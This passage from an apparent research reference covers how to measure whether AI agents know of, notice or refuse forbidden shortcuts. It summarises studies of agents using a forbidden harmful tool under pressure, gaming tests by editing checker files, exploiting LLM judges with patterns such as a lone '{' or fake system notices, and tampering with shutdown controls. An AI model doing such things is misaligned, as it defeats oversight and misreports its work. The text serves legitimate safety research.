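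Researchers already use crossed designs of this kind for related questions. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) describes one that separates the effect of giving agents a channel for reporting problems from the effects of the policy and of a prompt instruction. Prasad and colleagues' warning about misleading scores could serve as the general rule, because it did not name a particular shortcut.

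Finally, the researcher should try several wordings. If φ comes out between 4% and 7% for all of them, the exact wording probably doesn't matter much. If it ranges from 4% to 50%, no single figure is trustworthy.

### A forbidden tool that is already on the list

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tested what an agent did when it always knew about the harmful option. Its 979 scenarios cover cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical security and self-proliferation, which includes behavior such as an AI system copying itself or acquiring resources. Pairing each scenario with each of six kinds of pressure, such as deadlines or financial losses, gave 5,874 tasks.

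In each task, the agent has a safe tool and a harmful one, both simulated. The instructions explain that either tool achieves the goal, but they forbid the harmful one by name and describe the damage it would do. The safe tool then fails every time, with a message that the fault is in the system, not in how the agent used the tool. The agent can keep trying, stop, or use the harmful tool. If it doesn't use the harmful tool, it receives up to 12 messages that increase the pressure, with up to 12 turns to act at each stage. A single use of the harmful tool at any point counts.

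These are the percentages of tasks in which the agent used the harmful tool, for four of the 12 models and for the average of all 12:

| Model | No pressure | Pressure | Pressure, harmless-sounding tool name |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 40.3% |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 7.8% | 15.8% | 59.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 47.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 84.3% |
| Average of all 12 models | 18.6% | 46.9% | 64.2% |

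These instructions single out the harmful tool and explain what it does, which leaves little doubt that the agent was aware of it. The AppWorld agent, by contrast, could pass over "solution" as one more line in a list. When Sehwag and colleagues asked the models whether they were allowed to use the tool, the models said they were not in over 99% of cases. Some agents also explicitly weighed the option, justifying their use of the tool by arguing that the benefits outweighed the risks. φ is therefore probably close to 1, and the rates mostly measure willingness.

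For the same reason, these rates don't predict how often an agent would think of a harmful method by itself. An agent that uses the tool in 47% of tasks might never think of an equivalent method in ordinary work. The rates are also specific to situations where the safe route is blocked, as in one version of Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues' tasks, and the agent has many chances to give in. Even in the runs without pressure, the safe tool never worked.

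To estimate φ, a researcher would need to repeat the same scenarios without pointing out the harmful tool. The tool would still work, but the agent would have to find it in the documentation. The researcher could then divide the tool's rate of use in these runs by its rate in the original runs. The original instructions forbid the tool by name, so the new ones would need an equivalent rule that doesn't mention it.

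The last column of the table shows how much a tool's name can affect whether a model uses it. Renaming the harmful tools raised o4-mini's rate of use from 15.8% to 59.3%, even though the tools did exactly the same thing and the instructions included the same warning about them. In one scenario, the name changed from one about forcing a privilege escalation to one about enabling direct log access. If o4-mini used the tool in 2% of runs that didn't point it out, the estimate of φ would be about 13% with the original names and 3% with the new ones.

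The new names probably made the agents more willing to use the tool, but they may also have made some agents slower to recognize it as the one the instructions had forbidden. Those agents would have considered using the tool without considering that doing so broke a rule.

### Experiments that change what agents know

Some studies from 2026 compare agents that have and have not seen a shortcut, but they also change other things. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents examples of a teammate's programs from other tasks. The teammate had learned in training to get wrong answers past the automated tests, so its programs could reveal this method to an agent that had not thought of it.

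Given ten examples of a trick hidden in a test configuration file, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 84.9% of its programs, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 76.5%, and GPT-5.5 in 0.4%. The rates were near zero when the examples came from teammates whose training had left out one of the two stages that produced the trick.

Besides revealing the trick, the examples gave the agents working code to copy and suggested that a teammate considered the method normal. Both could raise use in an agent that already knew the trick, so the ratio doesn't show that Claude Opus 4.7 had almost never thought of it unprompted. Some agents may even have copied the file without realizing what it did. A different trick, which stopped the tests early, spread much less, with a rate of 18.6% for Claude Opus 4.7 after ten examples. Hu and colleagues suggest that the configuration files looked like reusable test equipment, whereas a bare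 command to exit looked unrelated to the task.

The low rates are also ambiguous. Hu and colleagues point out that an agent may not copy a trick because it doesn't recognize it, can't implement it or won't use it. GPT-5.5 probably could implement the trick, but the experiment doesn't show whether it recognized the trick and refused to use it. Telling the agent in a plain sentence what the file does, with no example to copy, would make it clearer whether the agent was refusing.

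In another part of the work, they described the tricks in the instructions and varied the framing from a request to cheat to a prohibition. They then trained four models with rewards that the models could earn by cheating. Prohibitions delayed and reduced cheating but did not prevent it. Every version named the tricks, so the comparison measures the effect of the framing but not the effect of naming the tricks.

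*Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) tested 17 models on 38 tasks each in an arm that neither named nor suggested cheating, and found 105 cases of spontaneous cheating. The rate was 30.5% on tasks that involved a research pipeline and 2.9% on more specialized ones. A second arm explicitly permitted cheating, so comparing the two would mix the effect of mentioning cheating with the effect of permitting it.

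The first arm also shows that the task itself can draw an agent's attention to a shortcut. In 57 of the runs with cheating, researchers looked for the first step at which the agent showed a tendency to exploit the scoring. They linked 27 of these steps to something the agent had just observed, such as exposed answers or a lax scoring rule, and 24 to the agent's own reasoning. An arm that doesn't name the option may therefore still hint at it. If the files expose the answers, φ measures how often the agent notices the shortcut with that hint present, and φ could be much lower in a similar task without the hint.

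## Whether training ever exposed the policy to the option

An agent may leave a shortcut unused because the shortcut never came up during training. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained, called the policy, attempts many tasks. A grader scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. If the policy never tries a shortcut, the grader can't reward or penalize it, so the finished agent may leave it unused despite never having learned to avoid it.

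### How an option can fade without a penalty

Most of the experiments below train the policy with GRPO. The policy answers the same prompt several times, and GRPO compares each answer's reward with the group's average. It then makes the answers that beat the average more likely and the others less likely.

This comparison can include only answers that the policy has produced. Suppose training collects 76,800 attempts, and the policy has a one in a million chance of using a shortcut in each. The shortcut then has only about a 7% chance of ever appearing. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) makes the same point about correct answers, many of which are so improbable that they never appear in a realistic number of samples. If a shortcut is missing from all 76,800 attempts, a researcher can be 95% confident that its average probability was below about 1 in 25,600, but can't conclude that it was zero.

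A shortcut's probability can also fall when the policy never tries it, because the probabilities of all steps add up to 1. Suppose a policy takes the official step with probability 0.90, a harmless alternative with 0.09 and the shortcut with 0.01. Rewarding the official step with a simple update raises its internal score by 0.10 and lowers the other two scores by 0.09 and 0.01. The shortcut's probability drops to about 0.0091, although nobody penalized it. Penalties for other steps do not reliably restore it. According to *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025), most of the probability that a penalized step loses goes to steps that were already likely.

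Zhou and Li found that options lost during training can remain usable (*Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, 2026). They trained a small Qwen model on a puzzle that asks for a target number built from a few given numbers, and grouped the solutions by their opening move, such as "4 ×". Between steps 50 and 275 of training, the share of all valid solutions that the model found in 320 attempts per problem fell from 34% to 11%. For 28 openings, the model found solutions at step 50 but none at step 275. When given one of these openings, the step-275 model completed a valid solution 53% of the time, about as often as the step-50 model.

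Correct solutions with these openings earned the same reward as other correct solutions, so the reward did not penalize the openings themselves. The openings may have become rarer because early attempts with them failed more often, or because other openings were already more common. These openings were harmless, but a rule-breaking shortcut could disappear in the same way and still work when something in the agent's task supplies the first step.

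### Which loophole a policy finds first

*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) tested whether the opportunity to learn an exploit predicts which one a policy learns. The policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, solved mathematics problems, and another language model judged whether each answer matched the correct one. Some such judges wrongly accept a lone "{", the words "Thought process:" or a bare claim that the answer is correct.

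For each flaw, they calculated the exposure, which is the number of rewarded examples to expect in one training step:

exposure = N × p × a.

Exposure is N × p × a, where N is the number of answers per step (256), p is the rate at which the starting policy produces the pattern, and a is the rate at which the judge wrongly accepts it. If a policy answers "{" 2.46% of the time and the judge accepts that answer 69% of the time, the exposure is about 4.3 wrongly accepted answers per step.

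On its own, the policy produced such answers in only 19 of 174,760 responses, counting all 14 families of patterns that the researchers studied. Even a judge that accepted every such answer would have given an exposure below 0.03. In three control runs, the policy did not exploit the most vulnerable of the four main judges within 300 steps. The policy had hardly ever tried the exploits, but an observer who saw only those runs might have credited it with honesty.

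Lyu and colleagues therefore planted the patterns before reinforcement learning. They fine-tuned the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing some of them with the 14 patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and they rotated these rates across three versions of the policy so that every pattern had each rate once. This let them separate how often the policy produced a pattern from how often the judge accepted it.

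The 36 main runs used seven judges. Four judges each graded three runs on hard problems and three on easy ones, and the other three judges each graded three runs on hard problems. The remaining three runs were controls. The researchers counted a pattern as exploited once wrong but accepted answers of that kind had risen by at least 5 percentage points in two consecutive evaluations.

Exploitation occurred in 12 runs. The first pattern to take hold had the highest exposure in all 12, the highest acceptance rate in 6, and the highest starting rate in 2. In 5 runs it led on neither rate, but the product of its two rates was still the largest. Planting more examples also seemed to help a pattern take hold. In the runs with the four main judges, a pattern took hold in none of 112 cases at the lowest dose, 2 of 112 at the middle dose and 7 of 112 at the highest, though the test for this trend narrowly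 missed significance (p = 0.056).

The 12 successes are less independent than they look, because those runs started from only three versions of the policy. Ten further runs are more convincing, since the researchers recorded their predictions before training. In six of them, each with its own starting version, they planted only two patterns and chose pairs for which exposure disagreed with one of its two factors. One run from each of the three settings looked like this:

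| Planted pattern | Starting rate | Judge's acceptance rate | Exposure | Exploited first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim that an advanced algorithm confirmed the answer | 2.13% | 61% | 3.33 | Yes |
| Claim that theorems prove the answer | 0.59% | 90% | 1.35 | No |
| "{" | 2.46% | 69% | 4.33 | Yes |
| "Thought process:" | 0.66% | 86% | 1.46 | No |
| Claim that theorems prove the answer | 1.40% | 90% | 3.23 | Yes |
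| Fake system notice | 1.87% | 30% | 1.43 | No |

Exposure correctly predicted the first exploit in all six runs, and the policy adopted each one within the predicted range of steps. In the other four runs, the researchers blocked one pattern with a rule, as a developer might after discovering a flaw. Exposure correctly predicted the next exploit in three of these. In the fourth, it predicted the fake system notice, but the judge accepted that notice barely more often than the policy's answers in general, so the policy gained little by producing it.

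### A rewarded exploit may still not spread

All the exploitation in the main runs occurred on hard problems. In 7 of 12 matched pairs of runs, the policy exploited the judge on the hard problems but not on the easy ones, and the reverse never happened. GRPO's comparison within groups probably explains this. If the judge accepts a share q of the eight answers in a group, each accepted answer receives an advantage of

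√(7(1 − q) / (8q)).

An exploit gets an advantage of about 2.5 if it is the only one of the eight answers the judge accepts, but only about 0.7 if it is one of five accepted. The hard and easy problems also came from different mixes of sources, so difficulty may not be the whole explanation.

Exposure also predicts only the first exploit. In three of the six runs with two planted patterns, the second pattern had taken over from the first by step 300, and in each of those runs the judge accepted the second pattern more often. The switch would not have been visible if training had stopped earlier.

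*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) gives another reason not to treat the starting rate as decisive. Across 325 runs on programming tasks, a policy that began with a higher rate of exploitation sometimes took longer for half its answers to become exploits. The order of the problems, the learning rate, the number of answers per problem and chance all affected the timing. More answers per problem tended to speed up exploitation, probably because they made a rare exploit more likely to appear. These findings are compatible with those of Lyu and colleagues, who compared several exploits within runs that used the same training settings. But an exploit could be missing from one agent and common in another because their developers put the same problems in a different order.

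The larger limit on both results is their small scale. Lyu and colleagues used one policy with 1.5 billion parameters, short training runs and patterns they planted themselves. A larger policy may discover exploits that nobody thought to count.

### When the examples arrive by accident

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan et al., 2026) studied exploits that nobody had planted. The models solved number puzzles by editing a program, but could also edit the file that checked the answer. Only two of eight models learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone. The researchers then fine-tuned the others on solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini, about 1.2% of which happened to cheat. After further reinforcement learning, two of these models reached peak cheating rates of 80% to 90%.

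Llama 3.2 3B's cheating rate stayed below 20% at first, but when Khalifa and colleagues raised the share of cheating examples to between 5% and 20%, it cheated in about 80% of attempts by the end of training. Its earlier low rate was therefore due more to a lack of examples than to an aversion to cheating. The larger Llama 3.1 8B hardly cheated even after seeing the original examples. Khalifa and colleagues report results for the higher shares only for three smaller models, so it is unknown whether the 8B model was averse to cheating or had still seen too few examples.

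### Why exposure is not consideration

Exposure resembles the two-stage formula, in which the rate of use is φ × s*. Both multiply how often something comes up by how often it then succeeds. The comparison is useful because either factor can make the product low, but the two cases have different factors.

In the terms of the choice models, the starting rate p is the product φ × s*, not φ alone, because Lyu and colleagues counted a pattern only when the policy used it as an answer. Two policies with the same p therefore have the same exposure, even if one rarely thinks of the exploit and the other often thinks of it but usually rejects it. A small model that outputs "{" may not have weighed any options.

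The acceptance rate is not s* either, because it describes the judge rather than the policy's preferences. Lyu and colleagues trained the same three starting policies on hard problems against two related judges. All three policies exploited one judge, but only one policy exploited the other judge. The judge's flaws influence what a policy comes to favor with more training but don't affect its initial preferences.

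Zhou and Li multiply the chance of starting a solution by the chance of completing it, which is somewhat closer to the two-stage formula. But the second factor measures ability, so it would also be high for an agent that could carry out a forbidden shortcut and would refuse to.

### Knowing an exploit without using it

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, tried to measure knowledge of an exploit separately from its use. They trained models on programming problems and rewarded them for passing an incomplete set of tests. One of the three ways a program could cheat these tests was to return an object that compares as equal to any correct answer. They used a complete set of tests, which did not affect the reward, to check whether each program really worked.

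To measure knowledge, they showed the model a fixed collection of cheating programs and asked whether each one solves the task, whether it would pass an incomplete set of tests, and how it could pass those tests while failing the task. Two other language models graded each answer from 0 to 5. The knowledge score is the share of programs for which all three answers earned at least 4. The exploitation rate is the share of the model's own programs that passed at least 80% of the incomplete set but less than 10% of the complete set.

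After training, an instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B had a knowledge score of 0.82 and an exploitation rate of 0.48. The version without instruction tuning scored 0.65 on knowledge but exploited the tests about as often. Beigi and colleagues suggest that safety behavior partly kept the instruction-tuned model's greater knowledge from leading to more exploitation.

That may be right, but the questions already contain the idea. The model sees a finished exploit, reads that the tests may be incomplete, and has to explain the gap. A good answer shows that the model can recognize an exploit it is shown, not that it would think of one while writing its own program. The questions are a kind of naming condition, so a model with a low φ could still score high. Beigi and colleagues also looked for this knowledge in the model's activations, but they recorded them while the model read the same questions.

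The questions alone don't produce a high score, though. An honest model scores only about 0.15, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 0.10 after the same training. Most of the rise in the larger models must therefore come from something they learned, but they could have become better at explaining flawed programs rather than developed a habit of looking for exploits. The score also helped predict behavior. Among checkpoints that exploited the tests in less than 5% of attempts, those with high knowledge scores did so in an average of 37% of attempts twenty steps later, compared with 5% for those with low scores.

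Because 0.82 is a share of programs that the researchers chose and 0.48 is a share of programs that the model wrote, the 34-point gap between them does not measure how often the model knew of an exploit and declined it. In the other 52% of its attempts, the model may have refused to cheat, not thought of cheating, tried to cheat and failed, or solved the problem honestly.

Beigi and colleagues also switched one model to the complete tests after it had learned to cheat. Exploitation fell from 40% to 3%, but the knowledge score stayed at about 0.73. When they brought back the incomplete tests, exploitation returned to 25% within 22 steps, compared with 164 steps the first time. They link this faster return to the surviving knowledge. Exposure is a simpler explanation, because a policy that still cheats in 3% of attempts produces plenty of exploits for the flawed tests to reward. Under either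 explanation, the low rate after the switch differs from that of a policy that never found the exploit, because this policy had often used the exploit and then lost the reward for it.

### What training records can add

A developer with complete training records can count how often a shortcut appeared and check what reward it earned. If the policy never used the shortcut, reinforcement learning did not directly train the policy to use or avoid it. If the policy used the shortcut often and earned less reward than it did for honest work, it is more plausible that it learned to avoid the shortcut, at least on similar tasks.

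The records are more informative if they include the policy's reasoning. Suppose neither of two policies used a shortcut in 76,800 attempts. The first rejected it in writing 5,000 times, usually before giving an honest answer that was rewarded, while the second never mentioned it. Training would have reinforced the first policy's written refusals along with its answers, but the second policy had no such refusals to reinforce.

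Finding no uses of the shortcut in these records is weaker evidence about a deployed agent than about the training tasks. If the shortcut's true rate were 1 in 25,600, a million similar attempts would contain about 39 uses, and the shortcut could be far more common on an unfamiliar task. Exploits can also change form. In Khalifa and colleagues' work, models that had learned to tamper with the puzzle's files later wrote the expected test answers into their programs on a different benchmark. A search of the reinforcement learning records for that second trick might have found nothing.

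The policy may also have learned of a shortcut before reinforcement learning began, even one that reinforcement learning never sampled. Pretraining text includes security reports, programming forums and accounts of people gaming tests. In Khalifa and colleagues' work, the two models that cheated without seeing o4-mini's examples presumably drew on their earlier training.

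## A test that separates inability, unwillingness and not noticing

An experiment with three arms can estimate how often an agent is able to use a shortcut, how often it is willing to, and how often it thinks of the shortcut unprompted. The design is original to this reference, but it combines methods that researchers have mostly used separately. Engländer and colleagues, for example, ran two of the arms on Terminal-Bench, where their agent used the script in 95% of runs when instructed to and 37% when not. Dividing the second rate by the first gives 39%, which is the rate of willingness multiplied by the rate of consideration, so each must be at least 39%. They didn't run an arm that mentions the script and leaves the agent free to choose, so we can't tell whether the agent was unwilling to use the script more often or didn't think of it.

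### Three arms and three rates

In the cloud-computing task, every run would have the same shortfall, tools and rules. The uninformed arm would include a neutral sentence, such as "Usage reports update every hour." The naming arm would replace it with "The transfer command moves credits between teams." The ordered arm would include the naming sentence and then add "Use it to cover the shortfall." The researcher would assign runs to arms at random and start a fresh copy of the agent for each run.

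Let k be the agent's ability, meaning the chance that it succeeds when it tries the shortcut (not the naming factor that k stood for earlier). Let w be its willingness, the chance that it tries the shortcut once it has considered it. For a fully able agent, w is the same as s*. Then

use when ordered = k

use when named = k × w

use when uninformed = k × w × φ.

Suppose the three rates are 80%, 20% and 1%. Then k is 0.8, w is 0.20/0.80 = 0.25, and φ is 0.01/0.20 = 0.05. In 1,000 uninformed runs, this agent would think of the shortcut in about 50, try it in 12 or 13 of those, and succeed in 10.

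The ordered arm helps interpret the named rate. A named rate of 20% could mean that the agent is able to take the option but declines four times in five, or that it is willing but fails four times in five. The ordered arm does not affect the estimate of φ, because k appears in both of the other rates and cancels out.

An agent may also refuse the order. If it refuses half the time, the ordered rate falls to 40%, and the calculation wrongly gives k = 0.4 and w = 0.5. The researcher should therefore count refusals separately. If the agent refuses in 150 of 300 ordered runs and succeeds in 120 of the other 150, k is 0.8, assuming it would have been equally able in the runs it refused.

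Any three rates that fall from arm to arm will match some k, w and φ, so the fit can't show whether naming the shortcut changes the agent's willingness, or whether the agent is more willing in the runs where it thinks of the shortcut by itself.

### What to count as use

Counting only successful shortcuts can miss many failed attempts. In *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of very long software tasks, 13.8% of 1,300 runs contained an action that looked like an exploit, and 10.2% delivered work that clearly bypassed the checks. None of these runs earned any reward, because the defenses caught every bypass that the audit found.

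If the researcher counts attempts in the three-arm design, k drops out of the calculation. The agent in the example would attempt the shortcut in 25% of named runs and 1.25% of uninformed runs, which again gives a φ of 5%. This method assumes that an agent unable to use the shortcut tries and fails. If the agent realizes beforehand that it lacks access, it won't try, so it will look unwilling.

Researchers also need a rule for what counts as an attempt. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of engineering work, counts an attempt only when the agent carries out an action whose purpose is clear from the commands themselves. This includes attempts that the agent later reversed or that were blocked. Reviewers may use the agent's written reasoning as support but do not require it, because models differ widely in how much reasoning they reveal. The audit also excludes trials that instructed the agent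 to attack the benchmark. Those trials belong in an ordered arm, and mixing them with ordinary runs would make unprompted use look more common than it is.

When uses are rare, a single scoring error matters. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues' automatic scoring wrongly flagged two runs in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had used the official tools and declined to tamper with the shutdown controls, probably because commands that only read a file contained a keyword associated with writing to one. If one of three recorded uses were a mistake like this, the estimate of φ would fall from 5% to 3.3%.

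The software that connects the model to its tools should be the same in every arm. When Prasad and colleagues changed it in BAITBENCH, GPT-5.4's rate of reward hacking rose by 4.7 percentage points and Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell by 4.2. Both changes could be due to chance, but a rise of even one point would double an uninformed rate of 1%.

The researcher should also fix the hypotheses and analysis before running the test. The UK AI Security Institute did this in *Propensity Inference* (2026), partly because critics had said that earlier studies of models' tendencies lacked clear hypotheses and proper control conditions. It collected over 600,000 samples from 23 models and varied 12 features of the environment. One of these was the presence of filler text, which the neutral sentence in the uninformed arm is meant to control for.

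### Three uses in 300 runs

A rate of 1% may rest on very few events. Suppose the agent uses the shortcut in 3 of 300 uninformed runs. The Wilson interval, a standard range for a proportion that works reasonably well when events are rare, is

[p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n),

where p is the observed rate, n is the number of runs, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.01 and n = 300, it runs from about 0.3% to 2.9%. Even if the researcher knew that k was exactly 0.8 and w exactly 0.25, φ could be anywhere from about 1.7% to 14.5%.

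That range is wide, but it rules out an agent that thinks of the shortcut in half its runs. Uncertainty about the named rate widens the range only slightly. If the agent uses the shortcut in 60 of 300 named runs, the range for φ becomes about 1.6% to 16%.

Most of the runs should therefore go to the uninformed arm. For these rates, the best split is about five uninformed runs for every named one. With 3,000 uninformed and 600 named runs, φ would lie between roughly 3.4% and 7.4%. Measuring willingness takes far fewer runs. With 300 ordered and 300 named runs, w would already lie between about 20% and 32%.

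### When the agent declines every time

If the agent never uses the shortcut even after being told about it, we can't estimate φ from rates of use. With no uses in 300 named runs, the named rate is at most about 1.3%, so w is at most about 1.6% when k is 0.8.

The researcher must then use transcripts, probes or menu removal to find out whether the agent had been refusing the shortcut all along or had never thought of it. Menu removal will often not help, because an agent that firmly refuses the shortcut usually makes the same choices when it is removed. Giving the agent a proper way to stop may make its refusals easier to see. In their follow-up with two Gemini models, Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues blocked the official route and supplied a script for reporting the problem, and 14 of 18 runs ended in an accepted report. A researcher could also ask the agent to list in its report any methods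 it ruled out. The request would not name the shortcut, but the agent might still think of it for the first time while writing the list.

### Combining a transcript with a probe

Using transcripts and probes together can correct some of the errors that come from using either alone. We can treat consideration as a hidden yes-or-no state in each run, then find the value of φ that best explains how often each combination of transcript and probe signs appears.

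Let T record whether the transcript mentions the shortcut and B whether the probe fires. The chance of a particular combination is

P(T, B) = φ × P(T | considered) × P(B | considered) + (1 − φ) × P(T | not considered) × P(B | not considered).

The formula adds the probability that the agent considered the shortcut and left these signs to the probability that it did not consider the shortcut and left the same signs. The likelihood of the whole experiment is the product of P(T, B) over all runs, and the researcher chooses the φ and error rates that maximize it.

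Medical statisticians use the same model when they have two imperfect tests for a disease that nobody can observe directly. *The cost of not having a perfect reference in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2016) notes that such models can have too many unknowns for the data to determine. The model here does, because the four combinations of signs provide only three independent proportions, while the formula has five unknowns: φ and two error rates for each sign.

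Runs without the shortcut help, because the agent can't consider a shortcut that isn't there unless it imagines one. Any mentions or probe signals in those runs are false alarms. Suppose they show that the probe fires 10% of the time and that the transcript never contains an explicit comparison or refusal. These are invented results for 1,000 runs with the shortcut present:

| Signs | Agent considered it | Agent did not | Total | Chance that the agent considered it |
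|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mention, and the probe fires | 80 | 0 | 80 | 100% |
| Mention only | 20 | 0 | 20 | 100% |
| Probe only | 120 | 75 | 195 | 62% |
| Neither | 30 | 675 | 705 | 4% |

The researcher sees only the totals but can work out φ from them. The probe fires in 80 of the 100 runs with a mention, so it seems to detect 80% of the cases in which the agent considered the shortcut. In the 900 runs without a mention, a 10% false alarm rate alone would produce 90 signals, but the probe fires 195 times. Each run with silent consideration raises the expected number of signals by 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70, so the 105 extra signals imply 105/0.70 = 150 such runs. Adding the 100 runs with a mention gives 250 of the 1,000 runs, or a φ of 25%.

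### Two signs from the same reasoning

This calculation assumes that the two signs are independent once we know whether the agent considered the shortcut, so the probe must detect silent consideration as often as consideration that the agent writes about. That is doubtful if both signs come from the same reasoning. An agent that discusses the shortcut at length also produces plenty of related activity for the probe to detect, while a passing thought may produce neither a mention nor enough activity to detect.

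If the probe detects only 40% of silent cases, the 105 extra signals imply 105/0.30 = 350 silent cases, and φ is 45%. The totals are the same, so no one could detect the mistake from them.

In medicine, the problem arises when two tests use the same kind of sample, because a poor nasal swab can make both miss an infection. Obradović (2022), in *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests*, therefore calculates a range for a test's error rate instead of assuming that the two tests' errors are independent. In one example, a rapid COVID-19 test missed 15.4% of the infections found by a laboratory PCR test. Suppose the PCR test itself finds only 90% of infections. The rapid test detects 84.6% of that 90%, or about 76% of all infections. If it detects none of the infections that the PCR test missed, it misses 23.9% of the total. Obradović's range for the true miss rate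 is 20% to 23.9%, well above the apparent 15.4%.

He also considers a weaker assumption about dependence, the "tendency to wrongly agree", meaning that when one test is wrong, the other is more likely than not to make the same error. For the agent, the probe would then miss at least half of the cases in which the transcript was silent. The 105 extra signals would imply at least 105/0.40, or about 262, silent cases, so φ would be at least 36% and the independent estimate of 25% would be too low.

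Recording the activations before the agent first mentions the shortcut would prevent the probe from simply detecting the mention. The probe's output would probably still be somewhat correlated with whether the agent later mentions the shortcut, because an idea that is strongly active early on is also more likely to appear in the text.

### Detergents on a virtual shelf

Marketing researchers have checked a hidden-state model of this kind against what shoppers reported. *Retrieving Unobserved Consideration Sets from Household Panel Data* (Van Nierop, Bronnenberg and colleagues, 2010) estimated consideration sets from choices alone and concluded that the method was reliable. A 2005 working paper with the same title (Van Nierop, Paap and colleagues) gives the details.

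In one study, 65 graduate students chose a laundry detergent once a week for ten weeks from a supermarket shelf shown on a computer screen. Shelf space, promotions, prices and positions varied. After each choice, students used sliders to rate how seriously they had considered each brand and how acceptable it was. A brand counted as considered if its average rating was above the midpoint. The main analysis used 416 choices by 48 students among six brands.

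In the model, each brand has a hidden score for each student and week. The score depends on the brand, its shelf space, whether it was on promotion, the student's habits and the previous week's score. A brand enters the consideration set if its score is above zero, and the student then chooses from the set. As in the two-stage formula, the likelihood sums over every set that contains the chosen brand, or 32 sets when there are six brands.

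The model's sets agreed with the students' answers in 78% of 2,496 cases, where a case is one brand on one occasion. The model excluded the brand in 1,369 of the 1,635 cases where students said they had not considered it, and included the brand in 589 of the 861 cases where they said they had.

These figures are less impressive for unchosen options, which are the ones that matter for an unused shortcut. The model automatically includes the chosen brand in the set. If students also counted every brand they chose as considered, 416 of the 589 correct inclusions were automatic. The other 173 are only 39% of the 445 brands that students considered but did not choose. Under the same assumption, a rule that people consider only the brand they choose would have been right in 82% of all cases, but it would have missed all 445 of those brands.

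The students' answers are an imperfect standard too. On one of the two sliders, students reported whether a brand was acceptable, which is at least partly a matter of preference, and Edenbrandt and colleagues suspect that even direct questions about consideration partly measure liking. Methods of this kind also assume, as Crawford and colleagues point out, that people's unobserved tastes do not affect their consideration sets. An agent that fails to consider a shortcut because of its values violates that assumption.

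The working paper found that considering one brand had little to do with considering another, both in the experiment and in 2,978 coffee purchases by 232 households. But the published article found that consideration was correlated across brands, mainly because consumers differed in ways the researchers had not observed. Differences between tasks could produce the same pattern in agents. Suppose one task makes agents both talkative and inventive, and another does neither. If a researcher pools the two, mentions and probe signals will be correlated even if they are independent within each task. The researcher should therefore estimate the model separately for each task and each AI model, as far as the number of runs allows.

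### What each explanation predicts

The table gives the expected results when one explanation applies in nearly every run. More than one explanation may apply to a real agent. For example, it may rarely think of the shortcut and usually refuse it when it does. "No change" means no more change than a comparable irrelevant edit would cause.

| Test | The agent cannot use the shortcut | The agent considers it and refuses | The agent has not noticed it |
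|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the shortcut | Few or no successes, though failed attempts may rise | No change, unless the agent takes the mention as permission | Use rises to the agent's level of willingness, which may be zero |
| Removing the shortcut | No change, except that any failed attempts stop | Usually no change; a different choice if noticing the shortcut had led the agent to other options | No change |
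| Blocking the official route | The agent gives up, reports the problem or tries the shortcut and fails | The agent gives up or reports the problem, unless it had refused only because the official route worked | The agent may start searching, and may then find and use the shortcut |
| Reading transcripts | Failed commands or remarks about missing access, if it noticed the shortcut | Sometimes a comparison or a reasoned refusal, but often silence | No comparison or refusal, though it may copy the shortcut's name |
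| Probing activations | A signal if the network encoded the shortcut | Usually a signal, if the probe can detect silent consideration | No signal if the network never encoded the shortcut; possibly one if it did but never treated it as an option |
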